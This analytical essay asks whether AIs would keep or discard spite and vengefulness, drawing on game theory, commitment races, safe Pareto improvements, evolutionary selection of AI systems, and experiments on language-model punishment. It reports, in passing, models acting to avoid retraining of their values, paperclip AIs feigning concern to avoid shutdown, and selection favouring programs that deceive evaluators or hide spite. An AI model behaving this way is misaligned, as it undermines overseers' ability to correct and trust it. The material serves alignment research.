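The numbers in the table also don't give an agent that already enjoys revenge a reason to switch. If it values each unit of harm at 0.5, it loses 9 units by its own standards when it takes full revenge for a mistaken attack, but would lose 9.375 if it took only 5 units from the attacker. An agent without the taste could protect itself through re-derivation. An agent that was ashamed of its vengefulness, or that only wanted relief from anger, could therefore conclude that giving up the taste would be safe. But an agent that wants the harm unconditionally would still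 be giving up something it values.

### What would change for everyone else

Punishment that serves a policy should end when the policy is no longer useful. Suppose an agent builds a shield that nobody can break through. It no longer needs to deter anyone, so it can announce that it won't retaliate against future attempts. An agent with a taste for revenge could build the same shield and still want to hunt down those who had tried to hurt it. An updateless agent might still carry out a threat it made before building the shield, because the threat was worth making at the time, but it would have no reason to make new ones.

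An agent that retaliates as a policy, only to deter attacks, should also be willing to replace its threats with a better arrangement. Suppose it agrees with its rivals in advance that anyone who attacks will pay it 4.5 units instead of losing 5 to retaliation. An attacker would still lose overall, since attacking gains it only 4. After a mistaken attack, the rival would lose half a unit less, and the agent would lose 5.5 units instead of 11.875.

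A mildly vengeful agent would probably accept the payment too, because having to pay also hurts the attacker. If the agent values each unit of harm to the attacker at 0.5, full retaliation is worth 1 unit to it, after subtracting the 3 units that retaliating uses up, and the payment is worth 6.75. If it values each unit of harm at 5, retaliation is worth 37 and the payment only 27, so it will refuse. In this example, the agent starts to refuse when it values harm at about 2.1 per unit.

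The agents may differ most in what they do when they have a choice. An agent that wants wrongdoers to suffer has a reason to look for old offences, prolong punishments after everyone has stopped watching, and prefer punishments that hurt more. An agent that only follows a policy of retaliation has a reason to do these things only if they make its threat more effective.

### Racing to commit

These advantages depend on an agent choosing a sensible policy, which it may be in too much of a hurry to do. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past bad behaviour led to their present options. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

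A vengeful agent cares about what others have done to it, which makes it harder to bully. An agent that has just deleted its vengefulness could easily lack that concern, and it would then need to commit to resisting threats before it learns that somebody has made one. If it learns of a rival's commitment first, it will do best to give in. Kokotajlo compares this with the game of Chicken, where the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit sooner than would be best for both, when it still knows little about the other.

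Kokotajlo imagines two AIs, A and B, that think briefly and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they disagree about what counts as bullying. Suppose they have 100 units of energy to divide, B can't use more than 60, and neither gets anything unless they agree. One standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two shares, which gives each AI 50. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could get. A could get 100 and B could get 60, so A receives 62.5 and B 37.5.

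If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B to the Nash standard, A will insist on 62.5 and B on 50. Each will see the other as a bully and punish it heavily. In Kokotajlo's story, the AIs meet many years after committing and end up in all-out war. Neither needs a taste for revenge, because both adopted their policies to protect themselves. The war's victims may still be no better off than if the AIs had hated each other.

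Two agents can fight even if they agree about fairness. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying each other's commitments takes time, both may lock in the demand before discovering that their demands are incompatible.

Kokotajlo argues that even highly intelligent agents could fail to see this coming, because the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough. He also thinks that devastating commitments will be easier for AIs to make than for people. A person usually needs a terrible injury, such as the murder of a parent, to sustain a lifelong vendetta, but an AI could alter its code. Kokotajlo says he holds these claims weakly, and he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. Still, the example shows that deleting the taste for revenge wouldn't be enough to make an agent's retaliation mild.

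### Making a clash less destructive

Agents caught in such a dispute might not be able to agree on who should get what, but they could still agree to make a clash less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement, an idea introduced by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in 2022, is a change to how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off, whatever they would have done without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) writes this as a function $f$ that replaces each combination of programs $p$ with another, such that

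$$U(f(p)) \ge U(p)$$

for every player and every $p$, with at least one player strictly better off in some case.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain why ordinary compromises can fail. In a game of Chicken, both players may expect to win. Suppose winning is worth 5 and giving way is worth 1. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way is worth 3 on average to each player, so a player confident of getting 5 will refuse the coin toss.

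They offer a different agreement. Each player writes down a move on a piece of paper, and both reveal their papers at the same time. The players have committed in advance to what they will really do for each combination:

| Moves on paper | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
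| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both write "dare", they hold a lottery that leads to a real collision with probability 5/12 and otherwise makes both swerve. In the other cases, player 2 makes a move that it would never choose without the agreement, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 1 then transfers part of this to player 2. For example, after writing "dare" against a player who swerves, player 1 transfers 3 and keeps 5.

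Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players face the same choice on a different scale, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume they will play the same way. The bolder player still wins, but nobody does worse than before, and a clash is much less destructive. DiGiovanni says such agreements can reduce the damage from conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring agents to agree on what is fair. The two AIs with different standards of fairness might therefore be able to use such an agreement.

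Spite makes these agreements harder to reach. Suppose player 1 subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. If it wins the original game, it values the outcome at $5 - 0.5 = 4.5$. It values the agreement at only $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$, because its rival gets more. A spiteful player that expected to win would refuse an offer that an agent with only a policy of retaliation could accept.

The players could look for another agreement that takes their spite into account. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if players can also make contracts with outside parties, a safe Pareto improvement exists in essentially every game that isn't constant-sum. In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is always an equal loss for the other. If two spiteful players each give the other's payoff a weight of −1, every game between them becomes constant-sum, because payoffs of $x$ and $y$ become $x - y$ and $y - x$,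 and nothing can make both better off. Two vengeful agents could end up in the same position once each believed that the other had wronged it.

An agent can also try to change what its enemies threaten by adopting a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about preventing something harmless as well as the things it really wants to prevent. Blackmailers can then threaten it with the harmless thing, and if it refuses to give in, carrying out the threat does no real damage. This works only if they are as willing to make the harmless threat as the harmful one. A blackmailer that wanted the damage for its own sake would have a reason to keep making the harmful threat.

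Even agents without spite might fail to use these methods. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) found that determining whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings. DiGiovanni adds that AIs, or the people directing them, might lock in commitments that rule such agreements out. For example, an agent that has committed to punishing every bully with its full strength may be unable to agree to a less destructive punishment. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), DiGiovanni plans tests to look for this type of mistake in AI models before they can make it permanent.

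## What happens over many rounds of revision and among many rivals?

An agent that gives itself a taste for revenge to deter a rival may still have the taste long after the rival has gone. Suppose the agent at first cares only about its own resources, so that $U_1 = x$. It expects its rival in the deterrence game to attack unless it looks ready to retaliate, so it visibly changes its utility function to

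$$U_2 = x + 0.5h$$

where $h$ is the harm it does to those who have attacked it. The rival now leaves it alone. Years later the rival disarms, and from then on the agent meets only harmless strangers, one in ten of whom damages it by accident. Each time this happens, the agent gives up 3 units to take 8 from the stranger.

Under $U_1$, every such act wastes 3 units. But the agent now has $U_2$, under which the 8 units of harm are worth 4 to it, so each act leaves it 1 unit ahead. Over the next 1,000 encounters, deleting the revenge term would save about 300 units of resources, but the agent would lose revenge it values at 400. It therefore keeps the term, even though its original reason for adopting the term no longer applies.

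Adopting the term may still have been a good decision. As in the original deterrence game, it was worthwhile by the standard of $U_1$ if dangerous rivals would make up more than one in thirty of the agent's lifetime encounters. An agent that expects to outlive its enemies by a million years should look for a deterrent it can later remove.

Miller and colleagues tell a story in which the same thing happens to kindness. An AI that wants only paperclips expects its programmers to switch it off, so it gives their desires as much weight as paperclips. Later it extends its concern to the rest of humanity so that other people won't fear it. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

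### Paperclips and thumbtacks

An agent that changes its values several times can end up opposed to what it first wanted, even though it approved of every change. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an AI that wants paperclips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks. To make the alliance trustworthy, both change their utility functions to give half the weight to each product. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its values. Some invented numbers show why they might agree:

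| Choice | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay alone | 100 | 0 |
| Form the alliance | 120 | 120 |
| Fight the third AI | 40 | 40 |
| Join the third AI | 0 | 300 |

The first AI joins the alliance because it prefers 120 paperclips to 100. With its new values, fighting scores 40 and joining the third AI scores 150, so it joins and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

A taste for revenge could grow in the same way. Suppose the agent with $U_2$ can join a league of avengers that requires its members to value harm to attackers at 2 per unit instead of 0.5. Over time, membership would use up 40 units of its resources and do 100 units of harm to its past attackers. The agent joins because this is a gain of 10 by $U_2$, though it is a loss of 40 by $U_1$. After joining, it will give up as much as 2 units of resources to do 1 unit of harm.

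Miller and colleagues suggest that when the paperclip AI first changed its values, it should also have made itself refuse any later change that was worse by its original utility function. If it does this at every step, each new change must be an improvement by every utility function it has had. It would then refuse to join the third AI, because joining would leave it with no paperclips instead of 40, and the agent with $U_2$ would refuse to join the league.

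However, the safeguard wouldn't let the agent delete a revenge term that was no longer useful, because deleting it would be an improvement by $U_1$ but not by $U_2$. And if an agent began with inherited spite, every later change would also have to be an improvement by its original, spiteful values.

The agent could instead let $U_1$ alone decide whether to delete the term. But then it would delete the term as soon as somebody attacked, to save the 3 units that retaliating uses up. If a rival knew this, it would attack. Miller and colleagues see a similar problem for alliances. An AI that values thumbtacks has little reason to trust an ally that could stop valuing them at its next revision.

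### Revenge with an expiry date

The agent might compromise by giving its vengefulness an expiry date. If it adds a revenge term and schedules the term's deletion for ten years later, it will then want to cancel the deletion, because it wants attackers to suffer in the eleventh year too. It would do better to write the date into the value itself, so that it cares only about harm done to attackers within the ten years. It would then have no reason to stop the term from lapsing, though it would have a reason to hurry its revenge.

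The date weakens the threat if attackers can hide. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance each year of finding a hidden attacker. With two years left, its chance of finding the attacker in time is $1 - 0.7^2$, or 51%. The attacker can expect to lose about 4.1 units, slightly more than the 4 it gains by attacking. With one year left, it can expect to lose only 2.4, so it attacks. The ten-year term therefore deters this rival for only about eight years.

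A separate time limit for each offence would work better. If the agent wanted revenge for two years after any attack, the threat would never weaken, and no grudge would last longer than two years. But the agent would always be ready to form new grudges. To end that too, it could let the whole policy expire every ten years and renew it if it still had enemies. The agent would then be exposed only if a rival could attack before the agent had shown everyone the renewed policy.

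Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an agent that gives a reward $t$ days away a weight of $1/(1+t)$. On Monday, it prefers 30 units on Wednesday, worth 10 to it now, to 16 units on Tuesday, worth 8. But on Tuesday the 16 units are worth 16 and the 30 are worth only 15, so it takes the 16. They think an AI that got its preferences from people could easily have this problem. If the 16 units are the pleasure of hitting back at once and the 30 are the benefit of staying on good terms, the agent plans on Monday to forgive but takes revenge on Tuesday.

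On Monday, the agent has a reason to stop its later self. It can change the weight to $1/(1+t+m)$, where $m$ is the number of days since it made the change, so that on Tuesday it still decides by Monday's weights. It could also weaken its taste for revenge, or make sure it can't reach the offender on Tuesday. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent might reduce its later self's intelligence so that the later self defers to the earlier one's judgment. An agent might therefore restrain its vengefulness without disapproving of revenge, because it expects to give in to the urge too soon.

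A vengeful agent could also cheat by exploiting differences between clocks. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that less time passes for an AI that travels close to the speed of light. If the agent's ten years were measured by its own clock, it could travel fast enough to make them last for centuries by everyone else's clocks. Its rivals would therefore want to set the date by a clock it couldn't influence.

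### One agent, a few peers, or a crowd

How much pressure an agent faces to change its spite depends on who else is around. Miller and colleagues distinguish three environments.

In the first case, one agent is so powerful that it doesn't have to care how others treat it. It has no strategic reason to adopt spite, since nobody can attack it or bargain hard with it. But if it already wants to harm others as an end in itself, nobody can pressure it to stop. In the earlier example, an agent with 100 units of resources scored 105 by keeping its spite and 100 by deleting it. Rivals could reverse that result by refusing to trust the agent while it was spiteful. Without rivals, it will keep its spite unless it has some objection of its own, such as shame. So an agent can keep spite it would have had to give up among equals if it becomes dominant first.

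Miller and colleagues suggest that even an AI that had taken over the solar system could expect to eventually meet other powerful agents elsewhere in the universe, and that its treatment of life on Earth would show them what it valued. This could give it a reason to avoid cruelty, though a weak one if the meeting was a billion years away or the AI could hide the evidence.

With a few powerful peers, the agent has to consider what each would do. Suppose each peer offers it a trade worth 2 units, but only if it visibly deletes its general spite. With two peers, deleting the spite scores 104 and the agent keeps it, but a third peer raises that score to 106 and the agent deletes it. But peers that attacked anyone who looked forgiving would give it a reason to stay vengeful. Miller and colleagues expect an AI in this position to make some changes to its values that depend on how intelligent it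 is.

The third environment is "hyper-competitive". Many AIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind is fatal, and the AIs don't coordinate to limit the competition. Each AI gives a fraction $p$ of its utility function's weight to influencing other agents and the rest to its own goals. If a higher $p$ brings in more resources, an AI with a lower $p$ than its rivals falls behind and doesn't survive, so $p$ approaches 1.

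They compare this with a starving city in which Lord Voldemort offers to free 70% of the residents from hunger, choosing those who mutilate themselves the most. Nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to death. Both the residents and the AIs would do better to agree on a strict limit, but an AI could secretly break such an agreement by showing its altered values to only one neighbour.

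Under these conditions it hardly matters which agents inherited a taste for revenge. If a visible taste for revenge wins resources, the survivors will have it, including those that started out peaceful, and if it loses resources, vengeful agents will delete it or die. The survivors may not all be alike, since aggression can work best when most others are passive. Miller and colleagues think an AI's original goal would probably keep a small weight, because of safeguards like the one that would have protected the paperclips. A trace of inherited spite could survive for the same reason, but it would be too weak to affect what the agent does while it struggles to survive.

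### What agents choose and what spreads

Values can disappear from a population even if no agent chooses to give them up, because agents with other values can leave more copies. This kind of selection and the agents' own choices can have opposite effects on inherited spite.

In the duopoly, a firm with a weight of −1/3 on its rival's profit would keep its spite against a rival with a weight of −1, even though it would earn 8 with the spite and 9 without it. Suppose many firms face rivals of this type and copy themselves in proportion to their profits. If half of the firms start out spiteful, only about 9% are spiteful after 20 generations, though none of the spiteful firms wanted to change. If their rivals cared only about profit, the spiteful firms would earn 17.28 while the others earned 16, and they would make up 82% of the population after 20 generations.

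The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply to him. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, pass on their traits, and differ in survival and reproduction because of those traits. AI development may well meet these conditions. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) relates them to existing practice by treating fine-tuning from an older model as inheritance, changes in the training data as variation, and the effect of benchmark results on deployment and funding as selection.

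Boudry and Friederich accept that such selection can happen, but object that it needn't favour selfishness. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and some for aggression. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, spite will spread only if it helps a system do what people select for, or if people fail to notice it. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) nevertheless calls natural selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures that works in software as well as in living things.

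People could also lose control of selection. Animal breeders have mostly selected for traits that don't affect their control over the animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that selecting AI for cognitive ability may erode people's control over it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, note that both sides consider uncontrolled AI evolution dangerous but disagree about how close it is.

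But AI systems that escaped human control might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent systems could use foresight to decide which of their traits to keep. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) similarly distinguishes selection among existing variants from agent-directed evolution, in which agents control where to search for improvements. A spiteful agent that could direct its own evolution would have the usual reason to keep its spite, but any competitors might still outgrow it.

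The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, separates these two influences. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, writes it as

$$\bar z(t+1) - \bar z(t) = \operatorname{Cov}_t\!\left(\frac{f}{\langle f\rangle},\, z\right) + \sum_n x_n^{\text{sel}}\,(z'_n - z_n)$$

To apply it to revenge, let $z_n$ be 1 if programs of type $n$ are vengeful and 0 if they aren't, so that $\bar z$ is the vengeful share of the population. Fitness, $f$, is the number of successors a program leaves, and $\langle f\rangle$ is the average fitness. The first term on the right is the effect of selection. In the second term, $x_n^{\text{sel}}$ is the share of successors that come from type $n$, and $z'_n$ is the chance that such a successor is vengeful. This term covers every difference between programs and their successors, including deliberate edits and mistakes.

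Suppose half of all programs are vengeful and leave 1.2 successors for every 1 that the others leave. Selection alone would raise their share to 54.5%. But if one in ten of their successors is not vengeful, the share falls to 49.1% and eventually settles at 40%. If more than one in six lost the trait, it would die out even though selection favoured it.

Harris shows that self-designing programs needn't become fitter over time, because a program can design successors worse than itself. He then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all exact copies. Under these assumptions, average fitness approaches the highest level that any lineage can reach, and locked programs take over. Spite could persist in such a population if some of the fittest programs had it.

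In Harris's model, people control fitness by deciding how much computing power to give each program's descendants. They could withhold it from spiteful programs, but Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators increases fitness, evolution will favour deception along with ability. Screening for spite could then favour programs that hide it. Programs in the model don't redesign their successors in response to what other programs do, so the model can't show whether a taste for revenge would spread because it deterred attacks.

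### Passing spite to a successor

Software can copy itself almost perfectly, so an agent that only copies itself should have little trouble preserving its values. Building a more capable successor with the same values is harder. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would face much the same problem as people do when they build AI.

A system may learn a different goal from the one its training was supposed to teach. Salib describes an AI that developers rewarded for opening locked chests in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Similarly, a vengeful AI that rewards its successor for punishing saboteurs might end up with one that punishes anyone near the damage.

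The AI may not be able to copy its goal directly into an improved successor either, because it may be no better than an outside inspector at finding that goal in its own network. Exact copies avoid this problem but create another if the goal refers to the agent itself. Salib gives the example of an AI that wants to bend as much metal as possible *itself*. If it makes a copy with the same goal, the copy becomes a competitor. Vengeful goals often refer to the agent too. If an agent wants to punish those who wrong *it*, its copy may not care when someone robs the original. The two could also develop grudges against each other.

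Salib concludes that an AI capable of improving itself would often have good reason not to. He considers the six possible orders in which an AI could learn to recognise the danger of self-improvement, improve itself, and give an improved system the goals it intends. He thinks this order is the most likely, because recognising the danger seems easiest and controlling the new system's goals seems hardest. He therefore predicts that progress would stall for a time at roughly human level, at least if the choice were left to the AIs. A spiteful AI that stopped improving itself at that point would keep its spite.

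This argument is weaker for an agent that decides by consulting an explicit utility function, since it could give the same function to a better planner. Salib also acknowledges that AIs might improve themselves for fear of falling behind one another, just as people may continue an arms race they would rather stop. He hopes AIs could avoid this by reading each other's code. Even then, people might go on building more capable systems.

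If AIs build successors whose values they can't control precisely, spite could disappear by accident. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of losing it. After 100 generations, only about 37% of lineages would still be spiteful, even if every spiteful agent had wanted to pass the trait on. If each agent caught and corrected nine out of ten such errors, about 90% would still be spiteful. But an agent that expected to lose 5 units if its successor wasn't spiteful would give up at most 0.045 units to catch errors at that rate.

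A peaceful successor is therefore poor evidence that its spiteful parent chose to make it peaceful. While the parent is still running, one could show it the successor and see whether it tries to put the spite back. If it does, the loss was an accident. Once the parent is gone, the successor has no reason to restore a wish it doesn't have. A peaceful agent could also build a spiteful successor by accident, and the successor may refuse to let it correct the error.

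## What do experiments on language models show?

No experiment so far seems to have observed a highly capable agent freely rewriting its own values. Researchers have instead studied large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to write by predicting large amounts of mostly human text. The models in these experiments couldn't edit themselves, so each result addresses only part of the question, such as whether a model has a motive to harm, whether later models inherit its dispositions, or whether it would endorse those dispositions on reflection.

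### Paying to punish

A model that gives up points to hurt a wrongdoer, when it can gain nothing by doing so, seems to have a vengeful motive. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player divided 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points could then give up some of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. Punishing took between 0 and 9 of the observer's points. Everyone was anonymous and each division was a one-off, so the observer had nothing to gain by deterring the divider.

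Their first study compared 1,017 adults with 4,068 simulated observers, each a persona played by one of four models. The models punished much more often than people did. DeepSeek-R1's odds of punishing were about 45 times the human odds, and those of OpenAI's o3-mini were about 12 times. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the divider kept 16 points instead of 15, then stayed high. The models were also less sensitive to the price, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher.

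Giving up points is a sacrifice only for an agent that wants points. A model that didn't care about its score could follow a rule of punishing unfairness however many points it lost, without wanting anyone to suffer. The punishment therefore doesn't show that these models want retribution for its own sake, let alone more than people do. Liu and colleagues also found that asking the models to rate their emotions made them punish more. It had the same effect on people, but the effect was larger for three of the four models. The divider had behaved no worse, so part of the punishment depended on how the researchers had set up the conversation.

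Vengeful people usually care more about wrongs to themselves than about wrongs to strangers. In Crockett's experiment with open and hidden punishment, the retributive pattern was weaker when the trustee had cheated somebody else. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found the opposite in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran 100 trials of each game, and the models punished this many times:

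| Model | Wrong to the model itself | Wrong to another player |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

GPT-4o nearly always punished on someone else's behalf but rarely on its own behalf, which looks more like enforcing a norm than holding a grudge. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no such difference.

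A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. All three in the table punished wrongs to themselves less often than their counterparts did, as one would expect if calculation were replacing an urge to punish. But DeepSeek's reasoning model punished wrongs to others slightly more often than its counterpart did, and it held out for about 22% of the money in the ultimatum game instead of 10%. The two models in each pair also differ in training, so this isn't a comparison of one model before and after reflection.

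In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model play ten rounds of a public goods game. After each round, every player could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another. How much punishment a player received in one round had almost no correlation with how much it gave out in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12, depending on model size). Teo takes this as a sign that the models don't retaliate. However, the punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only what each player contributed that round and doesn't mention earlier punishments, so the players may not have known that they had been punished.

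Three of the smaller models punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), punished low contributors more. So only the largest model's punishment responded to wrongdoing, like the switch $w$ that distinguishes vengefulness from general spite. Teo warns that the pattern changed with the wording of the prompt. The software also counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish.

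### Retaliation that pays

Models readily retaliate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but this is weaker evidence that they want to harm anyone. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments with the same payoffs as the grim-trigger example, so defecting always earns more in any single round. A model that stops cooperating after a betrayal therefore gives up nothing immediately, though it risks losing future cooperation. The prompts also told the models to maximise their total score.

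The models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini models retaliated against defectors and exploited cooperators. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even where this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most willing to make peace after a betrayal. The models seem to have had different policies on retaliation, but retaliating in order to win doesn't require wanting a rival to suffer.

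*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a case in which retaliation did reduce a model's own profit, though only slightly. Two firms compete in a market like the earlier duopoly, and they earn the most together if each produces 3.75 units. In round 6 the researchers made one firm betray the other by producing 5.625 units. The other firm, controlled by a language model, responded by producing 5. By the paper's profit formula, its most profitable response was about 4.69, so it gave up about 0.1 units of profit to reduce its rival's by about 1.8.

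In the next round, the researchers made the rival apologise by producing only 2.5 units. The model went back to producing 3.75 units, although producing 6.25 would have raised its profit by 6.25. It gave up over 60 times as much profit to forgive as it had to retaliate. Even the retaliation may not have been hostile, since the model produced 5 units, the same amount each firm produces when both maximise their own profit.

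Nobody can punish a player for defecting in the last round of a game, so that round can help to show whether the player values cooperation as an end or only as a means. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. In cooperation games with ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated 56% or 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

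A similar test for revenge would let a model lower its own score in the last round to punish a betrayal. Defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma wouldn't count as revenge, because a model that only maximized its score would do the same.

### Harming a rival to get ahead

An agent with general spite doesn't need to believe that anyone has wronged it. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight models choose between options that gave points to the model and to a rival model. One set of options is below. The last column gives the values of $s$ for which each option is best by the earlier formula for general spite, $U = x - s\,y$:

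| Option | Model's points | Rival's points | Best choice if $s$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 1/6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | between 2/3 and 3/4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 3/4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B. This could reflect mild spite, or only a wish not to trail the rival, since A would leave the model two points behind. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick moved from moderate choices to ones that heavily penalised the rival, even at a loss to itself. If it chose C or D because it wanted the harm for its own sake, its $s$ must have been at least two thirds.

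But the researchers had presented the game as an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so Llama may have harmed its rival just to win.

The models' choices are better evidence than the study's summary scores. One score is supposed to measure how much a model prioritizes its own points, but its formula gives models higher scores for taking fewer points for themselves.

### Do later models inherit a disposition?

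People still decide how to train each new model, so comparing successive models shows what can happen to a disposition when the model that has it doesn't control the next model's training.

Affonso found that cooperation can change greatly between models from the same developer. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 15.1% in GPT-4.1 Nano and 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3. Across all 25 models, scores for strategic reasoning and for coordinating with other players varied much less than cooperation did. This fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since models of broadly similar strategic ability can differ greatly in how willing they are to cooperate.

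GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation may reflect indifference to its partners rather than spite. But if a willingness to cooperate can nearly disappear within a few generations, a willingness to harm might also disappear or emerge without any agent choosing it. A spiteful agent that built its own successor would have to prevent this drift to keep its spite. The OpenAI and Google figures don't show whether it could, because none of the models was trying to prevent drift.

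Later training can greatly change how a model behaves. In Teo's experiments, instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed first-round contributions more than any other setting, including model size. This is some evidence against strong path dependence, at least for cooperation.

Training might also hide a motive without removing it. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) cites earlier reports that training a model to behave better can leave its internal structure in place while weakening that structure's effect on what the model writes. If this happened to a spiteful motive, the model could pass every behavioural test, yet further training might bring the motive back. A successor could also become malicious without inheriting malice. Affonso cites evidence that training a model on a narrow task can make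 it misbehave in unrelated areas.

### Would a model choose to become hostile?

In an informal survey in late 2025, 22 models from five developers rated how they would feel about having more, and about having less, of each of 173 traits, such as honesty, intelligence and hostility. The scale ran from 1 (strongly opposed) to 5 (strongly in favour). The survey's designer separately rated how well each trait suited a safe and controllable AI, and calculated how closely each model's answers matched these ratings.

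Every model opposed becoming more malicious, hostile, angry or harmful, with scores of 2 or below. But versions of xAI's Grok that answer without reasoning first didn't consistently oppose becoming more spiteful. Overall, the correlation between the answers and the designer's ratings was 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.5, between 0.51 and 0.67 for Google's models, and only 0.04 for Grok 4.1.

Some of the models may have been reacting to unpleasant words. When the designer controlled for how pleasant each word sounds, the correlations for models other than Grok fell by 31% to 77% but stayed positive. The correlations for all six versions of Grok became negative, four of them significantly. Because models from different developers disagree this much, their answers seem to depend on training rather than on a conclusion that every capable mind reaches.

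Newer and larger models weren't always more opposed to harmful changes. Claude Opus improved from 0.62 in version 4.1 to 0.72 in version 4.5, but OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.1 scored 0.58, lower than GPT-5 Mini's 0.73.

The survey tests for something like endorsement on reflection, but even a sincere answer wouldn't show what a spiteful agent would do. A friendly model that refuses to become hostile is like Gandhi refusing the murder pill, and a hostile model would have the same reason to refuse to become friendly. The models also answered questions about having less of each bad trait, but a model without spite gives up nothing by agreeing to have less of it. A better experiment would train a model to be vengeful, check that it accepts losses to take revenge that gains it nothing, and then offer to remove the motive.

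The offer would also have to be believable. The survey answers had no consequences, and the designer suggested telling models that their developers would really make the changes they chose. GPT-4o somewhat opposed becoming more sycophantic, although many people had criticised it for flattering its users. Some models have acted to avoid having their values retrained, which is stronger evidence of goal-content integrity than any survey answer.

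### Comparing answers with internal readings

Researchers can check what a model writes by comparing it with the network's internal activity. Wu and Shi did this with Google's Gemma 4 12B. They gave it a story about a doctor who finds out that a colleague is committing insurance fraud, and asked it to rate the doctor's possible motives for reporting him. They also used linear probes, simple formulas that use a network's internal activity to estimate how strongly it represents something.

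They put both measurements on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state a motive outright and 0 the level for texts that state an opposing motive. When the doctor reported the fraud within his clinic, they found:

| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |

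The model's ratings of the two good motives were well above its internal readings. For the two bad motives, the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. So the ratings seem to have overstated the doctor's virtue without understating any malice the model had detected.

The model could recognise malice when the story gave a motive for it. In a similar story about an insurance employee, a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues appeared in 8.5% to 16.3% of people's explanations and in no more than 1% of the model's. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, such a wish appeared in 55% to 93% of the model's explanations.

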